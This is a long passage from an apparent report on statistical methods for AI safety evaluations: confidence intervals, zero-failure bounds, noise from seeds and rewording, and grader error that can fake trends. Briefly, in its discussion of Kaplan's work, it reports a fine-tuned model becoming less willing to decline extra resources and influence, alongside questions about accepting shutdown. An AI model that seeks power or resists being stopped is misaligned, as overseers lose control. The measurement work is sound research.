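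Later simulations partly contradict this. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate and warns against the bootstrap with fewer than 100 items. For paired pass-or-fail data, though, he found that an older method by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and control of false positives than the Bayesian one. Their method adds one imaginary prompt to the count for each of the two kinds of disagreement between the models. For models B and C, it gives an interval of 0.7 to 9.2 points, close to the earlier result.

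### When a model never fails

A test with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive it for small medical trials in which no patient has an adverse event. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent prompts produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to a chosen small value α:

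upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n).

Setting α to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% bound. The rule of three, 3/n, approximates this bound well because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Setting α to 0.025 gives the upper end of the ordinary two-sided 95% interval.

| Prompts, no failures | Rule of three | One-sided 95% bound | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.5% | 7.2% | 8.8% |
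| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.18% |

A model with a perfect record on 40 prompts could still fail about one time in eleven. Clustering weakens the bound further. If a model behaved well in all 160 conversations of a test like Anthropic's, the two-sided upper bound on its failure rate would be 2.3% if the conversations were independent, but 21% if all ten conversations from each scenario ended the same way.

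The formula also gives the number of prompts needed to rule out a given failure rate. With one-sided 95% confidence, ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 prompts without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would get through 520 prompts without a failure only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against such a rate. The chance of a clean result rises to 59% at a true rate of 0.1% and 95% at 0.01%, so it does little to rule out rates that low.

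Suppose three successive models each record no failures on 100 prompts. Their true rates might have fallen tenfold, from 1% to 0.3% to 0.1%. The probability of three clean tests would then be 0.366 × 0.740 × 0.905, or about 25%. If the rates had instead risen from 0.1% to 0.3% to 1%, the probability would be the same. With equal numbers of prompts, a run of zeros limits how high the rates can be, but it fits a rise exactly as well as the matching fall.

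A series such as 12%, 5%, 0%, 0%, 0% can therefore support a claim that failures fell at first, but it can't show whether the last three models kept improving. Zeros also can't be plotted on a logarithmic scale, because zero has no logarithm. One common fix is to count half a failure instead of none. But then no failures in 100 prompts becomes 0.5% and no failures in 1,000 becomes 0.05%, so a larger test alone can make the newest model look ten times better.

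### Floors and ceilings

Failure rates cannot go below zero, which flattens a downward trend well before any model reaches zero. If the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) halve from each model to the next, six models could have failure rates of 40%, 25%, 14.3%, 7.7%, 4.0% and 2.0%. A straight line through the first three rates falls by 12.9 points per step, while a line through the last three falls by only 2.8. Someone comparing the two slopes might conclude that progress had slowed by almost four-fifths, although the odds of failure kept falling at the same pace.

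Fitting the trend to the odds instead of the rates solves this problem if each model has enough failures to count. It does not help if the test is so easy that every model passes nearly every prompt, because the slope will be close to zero whether or not the models differ on harder prompts. A test so hard that every model fails it also produces a flat line.

Anthropic's child safety results include an easy test and a harder one. On single harmful requests sent through the programming interface, five recent Claude models gave harmless responses between 99.90% and 100% of the time. Three of them scored 100%, and the system card gives no margin of error for those scores. In longer conversations, where a simulated user tries to draw the model into misbehaving, the same five models behaved appropriately in 84% to 89% of cases, with margins of 3 to 6 points. The single-request scores are too close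 to 100% to show much of a trend. The conversation scores are low enough to show one, but their margins are too wide to rank these five models reliably.

### What the prompts stand for

All these calculations extend a result from the tested prompts to others drawn in the same way. Researchers rarely draw safety prompts at random. They write requests they expect to be revealing, or collect attacks that worked on earlier models. A standard error of one point then means that another set of prompts, produced by the same researchers with the same method, would probably give a similar rate. It doesn't show how often the model misbehaves with its users.

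Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of textual similarity, prompts within the benchmarks were over three times as similar to each other as they were to the real queries. The finding is limited because the queries came from ordinary use, while the benchmarks imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. But the general point doesn't depend on this data. If the prompts that cause failures are almost absent from the test and common in deployment, a perfect score puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment.

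The mix of prompts matters so much because failures tend to cluster on a few of them. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures in three attempts, while a small number of pairs produced most of the failures. Suppose a model fails half the time on one kind of prompt and never on any other. If a tenth of the test prompts are of that kind, the measured failure rate is about 5%. The rate would be 0.05% in ordinary traffic, where perhaps one prompt in a thousand is of that kind, and 50% for an attacker who sends nothing else. Adding test prompts in the same proportions would make the 5% estimate more precise but no closer to either of the other rates.

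A measured failure rate can be used to forecast failures on future queries only if those queries resemble the test prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes such a forecast by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of queries, and repeats the calculation under narrower and broader definitions of failure. By that method, a model with no failures on 2,000 prompts could produce up to about 1,800 failures per million queries, using the two-sided bound.

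A test can also miss whole kinds of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound, updated after each output, on the probability that the next output will contain a failure substantially unlike any seen so far. In simulations, the bound held about as often as intended. It could help a team decide when to stop testing, but it too applies only to outputs produced in the same way as those already observed.

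When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The last question applies to language models too. If a grader catches only half of all failures and finds none on 100 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, twice the 3.6% that the formula gives.

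## Experiments that rerun and reword the same test

Several recent experiments measure run-to-run noise and wording noise by repeating a test on the same model, with the requests either unchanged or reworded.

### The same prompts with different seeds

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model picks the most probable token. At temperature 1, it draws a token at random according to those probabilities, and a random seed determines the draws.

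Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request at four temperatures, with five seeds at each, which produced 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku graded each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

Larsen's stability index for a prompt is the share of its responses that received the most common verdict. It equals 1 when all the verdicts agree and falls to a third when the three verdicts are equally common. He also counted flips, which are prompts whose responses did not all receive the same verdict. The table gives the percentage of prompts that flipped across the five seeds at each temperature.

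| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

These flips affect a model's overall score less than the percentages suggest. A prompt counts as flipped if just one of its five responses differs from the others, and a flip towards refusal on one prompt can offset a flip towards compliance on another. The average stability index was 0.977 at temperature 0 and 0.942 at temperature 1, so even at the higher temperature fewer than 6% of responses differed from the majority. With that much instability, rerunning a 200-prompt test would typically change the failure rate by at most 1.7 points, which the ordinary standard error already covers.

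The flip rate also depends on how many verdicts the grader can give. With three verdicts, an average of 24.9% of prompts flipped across all 20 runs. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, leaving two verdicts, the average dropped to 11.4%.

### Why temperature 0 still varies

At temperature 0 the seed should make no difference, yet 5% to 12% of prompts flipped. Rounding explains part of this. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers process requests in batches, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order of the additions depends on the batch. When two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digits can decide which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the response may differ too.

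*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that outputs at temperature 0 vary with the type and number of graphics processors, and that the variation nearly disappears when the calculations use 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested the batching explanation on three small models. On one kind of server, Kadadekar reran 55 cases in which the verdict had changed with the batch. The verdict changed again in 22 cases with the standard software and in none with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch.

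The grader, which Larsen left at its default temperature of 1, causes some flips by itself. Qwen 2.5 gave identical text all five times on 154 prompts, yet the grader returned mixed verdicts on nine of them, so at least nine of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the grader. If the grader was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it would have changed its verdict on about 51 of the 876, so it could account for more than half of the flips. For Llama, the grader gave mixed verdicts on only one of 643 identical sets of responses, so nearly all of that model's flips came from changes in its responses.

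Kadadekar reviewed 63 apparent changes by hand and found a larger share of false alarms. Only 17 were real changes in behaviour, and most of the others were artefacts of automatic scoring, such as a refusal that was merely reworded. His correction relies on one reviewer, but it lowers the rate of genuine changes in his first experiment to about 0.16%.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, found no changes in verdict when they ran 370 harmful requests five times each at temperature 0 on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The wording of DeepSeek's responses still differed in 98% of repeats. Their grader chose between two verdicts and ran at temperature 0, which removes two sources of Larsen's flips. Their four categories of harm also left out copyright, and in Larsen's detailed analysis of Llama, 89% of copyright requests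 were unstable. Whether quoting a song is harmful can be unclear, which may affect both the model's response and the grader's verdict.

### Splitting the variance

Rerunning a test makes it possible to separate run-to-run noise from prompt-sampling error. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, does this with the law of total variance. Let pᵢ be a model's probability of failing prompt i, and p̄ the average of these probabilities over all prompts. The variance of a single pass-or-fail verdict is then

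p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of pᵢ across prompts + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first term on the right is the prompt part and the second is the run-to-run part. With n prompts and K runs of each, the standard error is

√((prompt part + run-to-run part / K) / n).

Suppose two models both fail 20% of the time. The first always fails on the same fifth of the prompts, so all its variance lies between prompts and a second run adds no information. The second has a 20% chance of failing on any prompt, so ten runs of 100 prompts are as informative as one run of 1,000. A single run of 100 prompts would look much the same for both models, with about 20 failures each.

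A paired comparison largely cancels out the effect of prompts that are difficult for both models, but not run-to-run noise, because each model makes its random choices independently. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Sida Wang found that run-to-run noise usually contributed more to the paired variance than differences between prompts did. Averaging several runs can therefore make a paired comparison much more precise.

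On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing results by problem and averaging repeated runs each reduce the gap needed for statistical significance. If two models solve about half the problems and a team uses neither method, the gap between them must be about 11 points to give a p-value below 0.05. Either method alone reduces this to 8 points, and together they reduce it to between 2 and 4. To detect a true gap with 80% power, the gap must be about 1.4 times the significance threshold, or 3 to 6 points with both methods.

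The balance between the two parts depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, which tests whether models can predict what a program does, the run-to-run part was larger at temperature 0.8 and the prompt part was larger at 0.2, but the total hardly changed.

### Whether safety tests behave the same way

All of Sida Wang's data come from tests with correct answers. Safety tests could behave differently, because models refuse most of the plainly harmful requests every time, and a prompt that always gets the same verdict adds no run-to-run noise.

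Larsen's results allow a rough check. His four models failed to refuse fully about 17% of the time, and the total variance of a single verdict averaged about 0.14. Judging by the stability index, run-to-run noise accounts for at most 0.02 of that 0.14 at temperature 0 and 0.06 at temperature 1. In a paired comparison, this noise would outweigh the variance between prompts only if the two models' failure probabilities had a correlation across prompts of at least 0.8 at temperature 0, or perhaps 0.3 at temperature 1. Models with similar safety training could easily reach 0.3, but to reach 0.8 they would have to fail on almost the same prompts.

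*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured the noise directly at temperature 0.7. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about whether a model seeks more resources or influence than its task requires, and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Another model rephrased each question six ways. He also used 35 HarmBench requests. Every version of his two models answered everything twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers had to be noise. On the questions about resources and influence, the difference was typically about 3 points.

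When Kaplan compared one version of a model with another, the models' own randomness caused most of the noise, and the grader caused 2% to 16% of it. This agrees with Sida Wang's finding, but Kaplan's versions were copies of the same model with different extra training. Their results on each prompt should be more alike than those of models from different developers, so more of the noise from the prompts would cancel out.

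Kadadekar compared safety and capability prompts under the same batch changes. In his first experiment, with three small models, 0.51% of safety verdicts changed, compared with 0.14% of capability verdicts. When he extended the test to 15 models, the difference disappeared, and safety verdicts changed 0.94 times as often as capability verdicts. Rounding noise does not seem to affect refusals more than other answers.

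A panel of closely related models at an ordinary temperature will therefore probably show the pattern Sida Wang found. At temperature 0, or with models from many developers, different prompts may well be more useful than reruns.

### Rewording harmful requests

Reruns keep the wording fixed, so they cannot show how much a result depends on it. Zhou and colleagues wrote each of their 370 requests in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mix of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They gave all five forms to five models at temperature 0. The table shows the percentage of responses that their grader judged unsafe.

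| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 |

No form was the most dangerous for every model. Six of the 20 comparisons with the original wording were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and in most of those six the new wording was safer. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest failure rate on the original requests and the second lowest on the indirect ones. Some of that improvement is probably an artefact of the rewording, because the grader judged that only 82% of the indirect versions kept the harmful intent.

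Results for individual requests varied more between forms than the averages did. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of requests got a safe response in their original form but an unsafe one in at least one other form. Counting a request as a failure if any of its five forms gets an unsafe response raises Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate from 14.9% to 27.8%. This higher rate helps estimate what a persistent attacker could achieve, but adding more forms can raise it and never lower it. It is not a better estimate of the average failure rate, and it is comparable across models only if every model receives the same forms.

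Some rewordings affect most models in the same direction. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports a multilingual test in which paraphrased HarmBench requests had a lower overall success rate than the main versions on six of seven models.

System prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, may matter less. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on how models use stored memories about their users, replaced a ChatGPT-style system prompt with Claude-style and Gemini-style ones and found no systematic effect. But the check used only 50 samples, so a failure rate near 58%, like GPT-5.2's for flattering agreement with the user, has a margin of error of about 14 points. Two other models failed every time under all three prompts, so their failure rates could not have gone any higher.

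### Half of the variance or almost none

Estimates of how much wording affects results vary widely. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) attributes about half of the variance in most open models' results, and over a quarter for the commercial models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to input changes that preserve meaning. Messing attributes less than 0.5% of the variance in a safety score to prompt wording. The studies reworded different things, used different tasks and measured different variances.

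Romanou and colleagues changed the questions on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Their changes included paraphrases, typos, split words, extra spaces and stray quotation marks. Paraphrasing alone usually did little damage. On the multiple-choice tests, the worst paraphrase lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by at most 1.2 points for each of the six open models, but by 5.7 points for GPT-5. They ran each version once, so their estimate includes run-to-run noise, and they describe it as an upper bound.

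Messing reworded the instructions to the graders, not the safety prompts or responses. That explains only part of the disagreement, because he also reworded the input on MMLU, which Romanou and colleagues used too, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%.

The remaining difference comes largely from what each study measures. Romanou and colleagues measure how often individual answers switch between right and wrong, whereas Messing measures how much the average score moves. If a rewording turns 10% of prompts from safe to unsafe and another 10% from unsafe to safe, a fifth of the verdicts change but the failure rate stays the same. There is a milder version of this in Zhou and colleagues' data, where results for individual requests are unstable but the averages are fairly stable.

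Even within one experiment, how much of the variance prompts explain can depend on the outcome measured. Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, found that prompts explained 36% of the variance in how original a model's ideas were but only 4% in how many ideas it produced.

Rewording a grader's instructions can also change the measured rate of harmful responses. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to grade the same responses from six models to 400 HarmBench requests. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points.

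Copyright requests caused most of this variation. Their harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 versions, while no other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Zhang also used a single grader, so the result includes any quirks in how that grader responds to a particular phrase. Messing averaged over three graders and separated such quirks from the general effect of wording. Zhang had no human labels to show which version was most accurate.

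### What reaches the trend

If rewording a test raises every model's failure rate by the same amount, the slope of the fitted trend doesn't change. An unusually hard set of prompts affects the results in much the same way.

Averaged over the five models, the failure rates in Zhou and colleagues' table range from 7.9% for the indirect form to 12.5% for the Chinese one. A shift shared by all the models would not affect a trend. Once that shift is subtracted, individual models still deviate by about 3 points, partly because the number of requests was limited. These deviations act like extra scatter between models. In the earlier six-model example, with 100 prompts per model and 8 points of scatter, adding 3 points would widen the interval for the slope from ±5.9 to ±6.3 points per unit. More prompts in the same style of wording would not remove this error, but averaging over several wordings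 would reduce it.

Rerunning the test improves the estimate of the trend even less than it improves a comparison of two models. If run-to-run variance makes up half the error in each measured rate, removing all of it would narrow the same interval from ±5.9 to ±5.6.

Part of the scatter between models could be chance, because a developer normally trains a frontier model only once. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random starting values. On 13 capability benchmarks, the standard deviation between copies ranged from about 0.2 to 2.2 points. When Kaplan repeated some of his extra training with new seeds, the safety results also agreed within their intervals. If full-scale safety training is this repeatable, most of the scatter in a panel reflects real differences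 in how developers build their models.

A wording effect that grows or shrinks with capability is more serious, because it changes the slope of the trend line. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested five Qwen3.5 models of different sizes on harmful requests, replacing words that tend to trigger refusals. The substitutions reduced refusals by 20 points in the 2-billion-parameter model and by 8 points in the 27-billion-parameter model. On those requests, a test with the substitutions would therefore show safety improving with size by roughly 12 points more than a test with the original words. On a second set of prompts, the effect was no smaller in the larger models, so the change in slope also depends on the prompts.

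Test settings such as temperature can also change the results. In one experiment in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In Larsen's data, full compliance was least common at temperature 1, possibly because the responses became less coherent. A team that tests older and newer models at different temperatures could mistake either effect for a trend.

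Kaplan found a much larger effect from letting a model reason before it answers. He trained one model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and a copy only on correct advice. The first model was 30 points less likely than the copy to decline extra resources and influence with reasoning off, but almost equally likely with it on. If the older models in a panel answer at once and the newer ones reason first, the slope includes the effect of reasoning, and rerunning the test would not separate that effect from a change in the models' underlying tendencies.

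## Experiments that change the grader

A team can keep the models, prompts and responses fixed and change only the grader. Any change in the failure rate then comes from the grading. Grading distorts a safety trend mainly when the grader is stricter with some models than with others.

### One set of responses, three graders

Messing took 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers 12 kinds of hazard, and collected responses from four models: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. After dropping three refusals, he had 141 items, each a prompt with one model's response. Three language models graded every item as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the instructions and three temperatures, and repeated each combination eight times. This produced 50,760 verdicts and cost about $12.

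He analysed the verdicts with a mixed model, a regression that divides the variation among its sources. Without the terms for temperature, it is

verdict = average + item + wording + grader + (item × wording) + (item × grader) + (wording × grader) + residual.

The grader term is a grader's overall strictness. The item × grader term covers disagreement about particular responses, such as when one grader is harsher than another on one response but more lenient on a different one. The residual includes run-to-run noise.

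The item × grader term had the largest share of the variance, 43.9%, far more than the wording of the instructions. The graders agreed on most items, and about 94% of verdicts were "safe". Most of the disagreement came from a few borderline cases in which the graders differed over whether a refusal was good enough. The share depends heavily on the method, and it rose from 44% to 87% when Messing refitted the model using the odds of a safe verdict. The term stayed among the two largest when he left out each grader in turn, so the disagreement doesn't come from one bad grader. In a separate check with three stronger graders, all frontier models, the term's share was about two and a half times as high as with the original, more mixed set.

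### Errors that more prompts leave in place

Messing uses the estimated variances to project how precise other test designs would be. With N items, V wordings of the grader's instructions, M graders and R repeats, a simplified version of his formula is

variance of the average = item / N + (item × grader) / NM + wording / V + (wording × grader) / VM + residual / NVMR,

where each name stands for the variance of that term. Disagreement about particular items has N in its denominator, so it averages out as a team adds prompts. The two wording terms do not. If a team uses one grader with one set of instructions, whatever shift that combination causes affects every verdict, however many there are. A grader's overall strictness doesn't average out over prompts either. The formula leaves it out because Messing treats the grader as a deliberate choice, and he recommends reporting how much the result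 depends on it.

The usual standard error reflects only the variation between prompts, so it becomes more misleading as a test grows. Suppose the failure rate is 10% and the choice of grader and instructions typically shifts it by 2 points. With 100 prompts, the usual standard error is 3.0 points, and including the variation from grader and instructions raises it to 3.6. A nominal 95% interval based on the usual standard error then contains the true rate about 90% of the time. With 2,500 prompts, the usual standard error falls to 0.6 points but the full one falls only to 2.1, and the interval contains the true rate about 43% of the time.

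In Messing's safety data, the usual standard error was 43% too small, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 80% of the time. On a second task, rating political ideology on a five-point scale, they contained it only 49% of the time. Including the other sources of error raised coverage to 93% on both tasks.

For the safety test, using three wordings and three graders instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the original cost. Grading fewer items with more graders could lower the standard error by 9% without spending more.

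These figures are for the error in an average over responses from four models. Messing's analysis doesn't include interactions between the grader and the model being tested, the part of grader error that could change the slope of a trend line.

### How a grader can create a trend

Grader error can be noise or bias. Noise has no consistent direction, as when Larsen's grader gave mixed verdicts on identical text, and it averages out over enough responses. Bias moves the measured rate in the same direction each time, so adding prompts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. Random mistakes on individual responses can also bias the overall rate, because safe responses usually far outnumber failures and a grader therefore has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a failure.

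Two numbers describe these mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the grader catches, and specificity is the share of safe responses that it passes as safe. The rate a team observes is

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model, its errors multiply the slope of the trend by sensitivity + specificity − 1. With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, that factor is 0.85, so a real trend looks 15% shallower than it is. The errors don't create a trend where there is none.

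Suppose that stronger models' bad answers are harder to recognise. In this invented panel, every model truly fails 10% of the time and the grader's specificity stays at 95%, but its sensitivity falls from 90% for the weakest model to 60% for the strongest.

| Model, weakest to strongest | True failure rate | Sensitivity | Failures caught (% of responses) | False alarms (% of responses) | Observed failure rate |
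|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 84% | 8.4 | 4.5 | 12.9% |
| 3 | 10% | 78% | 7.8 | 4.5 | 12.3% |
| 4 | 10% | 72% | 7.2 | 4.5 | 11.7% |
| 5 | 10% | 66% | 6.6 | 4.5 | 11.1% |
| 6 | 10% | 60% | 6.0 | 4.5 | 10.5% |

The observed failure rate falls by more than a fifth although no model is safer than any other. More prompts would make this false trend clearer. With enough prompts to measure the rates precisely, the observed rate falls at every step from the weakest of the six models to the strongest, and a permutation test gives a p-value of about 0.003. If the grader's specificity fell as models got stronger, the stronger models would look more dangerous than they are.

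### Checking graders against people

To learn whether real graders' error rates change this much, researchers have to compare the graders' verdicts with human labels. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open harmful-content detectors on 100 responses, half of which a majority of three people had labelled harmful. They had another language model rewrite the responses in different styles without changing the substance. A human who labelled the rewritten versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. The table compares the original responses with versions written as stories.

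| Grader | Sensitivity, original | Sensitivity, as a story | Specificity, original | Specificity, as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's grader | 88% | 64% | 78% | 86% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 30% | 90% | 96% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96% | 98% | 88% | 82% |
| WildGuard | 98% | 88% | 88% | 94% |

Each percentage rests on only 50 responses. WildGuard went from missing one harmful response to missing six, which could be chance. HarmBench's grader went from missing six to missing 18, which is too large a change to dismiss as chance. Style alone can therefore lower sensitivity by nearly as much as in the invented panel. Models from different generations write differently, but Eiras and colleagues did not test whether more capable models write in the styles that make graders miss harmful responses.

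*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents with long-term memory, shows how a grader's error rate can differ between conditions. The study compared an automated grader with a human annotator on 855 pairs of responses, one produced with memory and one without. The grader wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe responses without memory (5%) and 112 of 678 with memory (17%). It missed very few unsafe responses in either condition. By the human labels, memory raised the failure rate from 9.7% to 20.7%, an increase of 11 points. By the grader's verdicts, the rate rose from 13.3% to 33.6%, an increase of 20 points, which is nearly double the increase by the human labels.

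An automated grader that errs more on one model than on another can also make the two look different when human graders find little difference. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, reanalysed a 2024 comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. The automated grader scored o1 as safe on 87.5% of them and Claude on 78.9% (p-value about 0.004). Human graders scored o1 as safe on 92% and Claude on 90% (p-value about 0.38). The automated grader had therefore understated Claude's safety by 11 points and o1's by less than five. Beyer and colleagues estimated the automated scores from a published chart, so these figures are approximate. A trend line drawn through the two automated scores would have shown an improvement of almost nine points from Claude to o1, while the human scores differed by only two.

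In a much larger experiment, Beyer and colleagues ran two common graders on 5.27 million responses from 25 models. The attack success rates from the two graders differed by up to 24 points, and the gap varied by model, even among four models built from the same base. With that many responses, sampling error can't explain the gap. The experiment had no human labels, so it doesn't show which grader was more accurate.

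*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has a larger set of human labels. Its researchers and paid labellers rated 6,642 responses from four open models to harmful requests, most of them under jailbreak attempts, and judged 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used graders did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time.

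The team labelled only responses that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful, which removed nearly all the plain refusals that any grader gets right. The result therefore applies to difficult cases and doesn't mean that graders get half of an ordinary safety test wrong. Difficult cases matter most when a test makes many attempts at each request and counts one flagged response as a success, because every attempt is another chance of a false alarm. The team didn't label the responses that the first grader had passed, so the data can't show how many harmful ones that grader missed.

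Accuracy in that study also varied with the model being graded. On plain requests, the accuracy of HarmBench's grader ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Responses from smaller models were slightly harder to grade on average, the reverse of the pattern in the invented panel. Graders also err in different directions. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, three graders missed more violations than they falsely reported, while another falsely reported more than it missed. These studies show that false trends are a realistic danger, but they don't establish that graders generally favour stronger models.

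### Correcting the rate

If a team knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the equation for the true rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) adapt it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In the invented panel, the correction gives (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 10% for the weakest model and (0.105 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 10% for the strongest, so the false trend disappears.

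The correction works only if the error rates apply to the model being corrected. Suppose the team measured sensitivity on the weakest model and used 90% for all six. The strongest model's corrected rate would be 0.055 / 0.85, or 6.5%. The false improvement would be 3.5 points, larger than the 3 points in the uncorrected data. Lee and colleagues show that the method still works if the share of failures differs between the human-labelled responses and the test, but they assume that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates in both. That assumption may not hold across the models in a safety trend, so each model, or at least each part of the capability range, needs its own labels.

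A corrected rate is also less certain than the raw one. Let q be the observed rate on n prompts, θ the corrected rate, and Se and Sp the sensitivity and specificity, which the team estimates from m₁ failures and m₀ safe responses with human labels. The variance is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

The denominator is less than 1, so dividing by it magnifies every error in the numerator. The next table applies the formula to the invented panel with 500 prompts per model. The last row also uses 100 labelled failures and 100 labelled safe responses for each model.

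| | Weakest model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| Observed failure rate | 13.5% | 10.5% |
| Its usual standard error (points) | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Corrected failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Standard error if the error rates are known exactly (points) | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Standard error if they come from the human labels (points) | 2.9 | 4.4 |

The 95% interval for the difference between these two models is about ±10 points. The correction removes the false trend, but the team could no longer detect a modest real one.

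Most of the added uncertainty comes from specificity, because 90% of responses are safe and a small error in the false-alarm rate affects all of them. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the labelling effort. For the weakest model, the rule gives a ratio of about 4.5 safe responses to every failure.

Dropping the automated grader may be simpler. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen responses from the weakest model, its failure rate would have a standard error of 2.1 percentage points and need no correction. Lee and colleagues compared corrected grader estimates with estimates from human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven graders they tried was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to do better, though one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

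Before published error rates go into the formula, someone needs to check what they are shares of. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6% for its grader, but both are shares of all 270 responses checked. The paper's other figures imply that the grader missed about 13% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones. Someone who used the published false positive rate would set specificity at 96% instead of about 87%.

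*LLM judges on trial*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), proposes a regression that estimates grader effects and model scores together. When fitting a trend, such a regression could let the gap between human and automated verdicts change with capability. AISI also notes that graders tend to favour long responses and models from their own family. The preference for their own family is a concern for panels like Guo and Wolfe's, in which the grader was also the top-scoring model.

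### What agreement proves

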